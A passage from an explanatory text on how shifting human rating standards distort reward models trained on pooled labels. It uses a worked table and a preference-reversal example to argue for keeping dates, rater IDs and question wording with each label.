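Adding back 8 points works only when acceptability has fallen by about the same amount for every style. If the order of preference has changed, the company could train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, on last year's votes alone and use it to estimate how last year's raters would have scored new pictures. The model would be least reliable for styles that were rare last year, which may be the ones the company most wants to test.

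### Why training labels need dates

Developers often pool several years of labels to train a reward model. If the standard has changed, the pooled labels can teach the model a preference that nobody ever had. Here raters accept glossy and plain pictures equally often in each year, but they have become stricter, and most of the newer pictures are glossy:

| | Acceptable in 2024 | Acceptable in 2026 | Acceptable in the pooled labels |
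|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures | 60% (80% of that year's labels) | 45% (20% of that year's labels) | 57% |
| Glossy pictures | 60% (20% of that year's labels) | 45% (80% of that year's labels) | 48% |

A model trained on the same number of labels from each year, but without their dates, would learn that gloss makes a picture less acceptable. If each label has a date, the developer can fit a separate standard for each year, which removes the 9-point difference.

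Choices between two pictures avoid this problem, but they still need dates in case preferences reverse. If 60% of raters chose the glossy picture in 2024 and 40% choose it in 2026, a model trained without dates will learn that people are indifferent, which wasn't true in either year.

Son and colleagues' method discounts older votes, so it needs the date of each vote. It allows preferences to jump at any moment, but its theoretical guarantee depends on a limit to their total change. With dates, a developer can also test whether a model trained only on recent votes predicts new votes on the reference pairs better than one trained on all votes.

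The developer should keep the rater's ID, the wording of the question and the type of session with each label, because a date alone doesn't show why a judgment differs from an earlier one. If the developer later discovers that the 2026 raters came from a different recruitment site, it can reweight or remove their labels and retrain the model.
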